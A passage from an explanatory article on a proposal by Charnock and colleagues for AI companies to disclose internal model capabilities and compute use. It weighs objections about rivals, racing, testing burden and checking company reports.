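Companies could object that these answers would help their rivals. Disclosing a new model family might reveal a large training run long before release, and disclosing a change in the use of computing power might reveal a new research strategy. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies tell regulators first and the public after a short delay, and replace exact amounts of computing power with summaries. However, the capability gap may be gone by the time the public hears of it. Requiring benchmark scores is easier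 to defend, since they show how good a model is without revealing how the company made it.

Disclosure could also make companies race. If one company reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, others may feel they have to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would keep such figures to confidential reports where necessary, and they expect the benefits of oversight to outweigh the remaining risk. Secrecy doesn't remove the danger either, since rumours alone started OpenAI's rush to work on the Millennium problems in September.

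The burden of testing looks like the weakest objection for large developers, because they already run many long agentic benchmarks before a launch, even though these are expensive and hard to run reliably. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come from setting up the process, although they did not estimate that cost. The strongest models may soon saturate the benchmarks they name, which is a bigger problem because it would make the gap look smaller than it is.

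They acknowledge that outsiders could not easily check the reports, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written statement can be held against them later. This deterrent works best for a model that eventually goes on sale, when customers can test it. If a model stays inside the company, an outsider needs access to it to check the report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave METR access to their most capable internal models in early 2026. According to Pistillo, METR found that these models were on average about two months ahead of the public ones.
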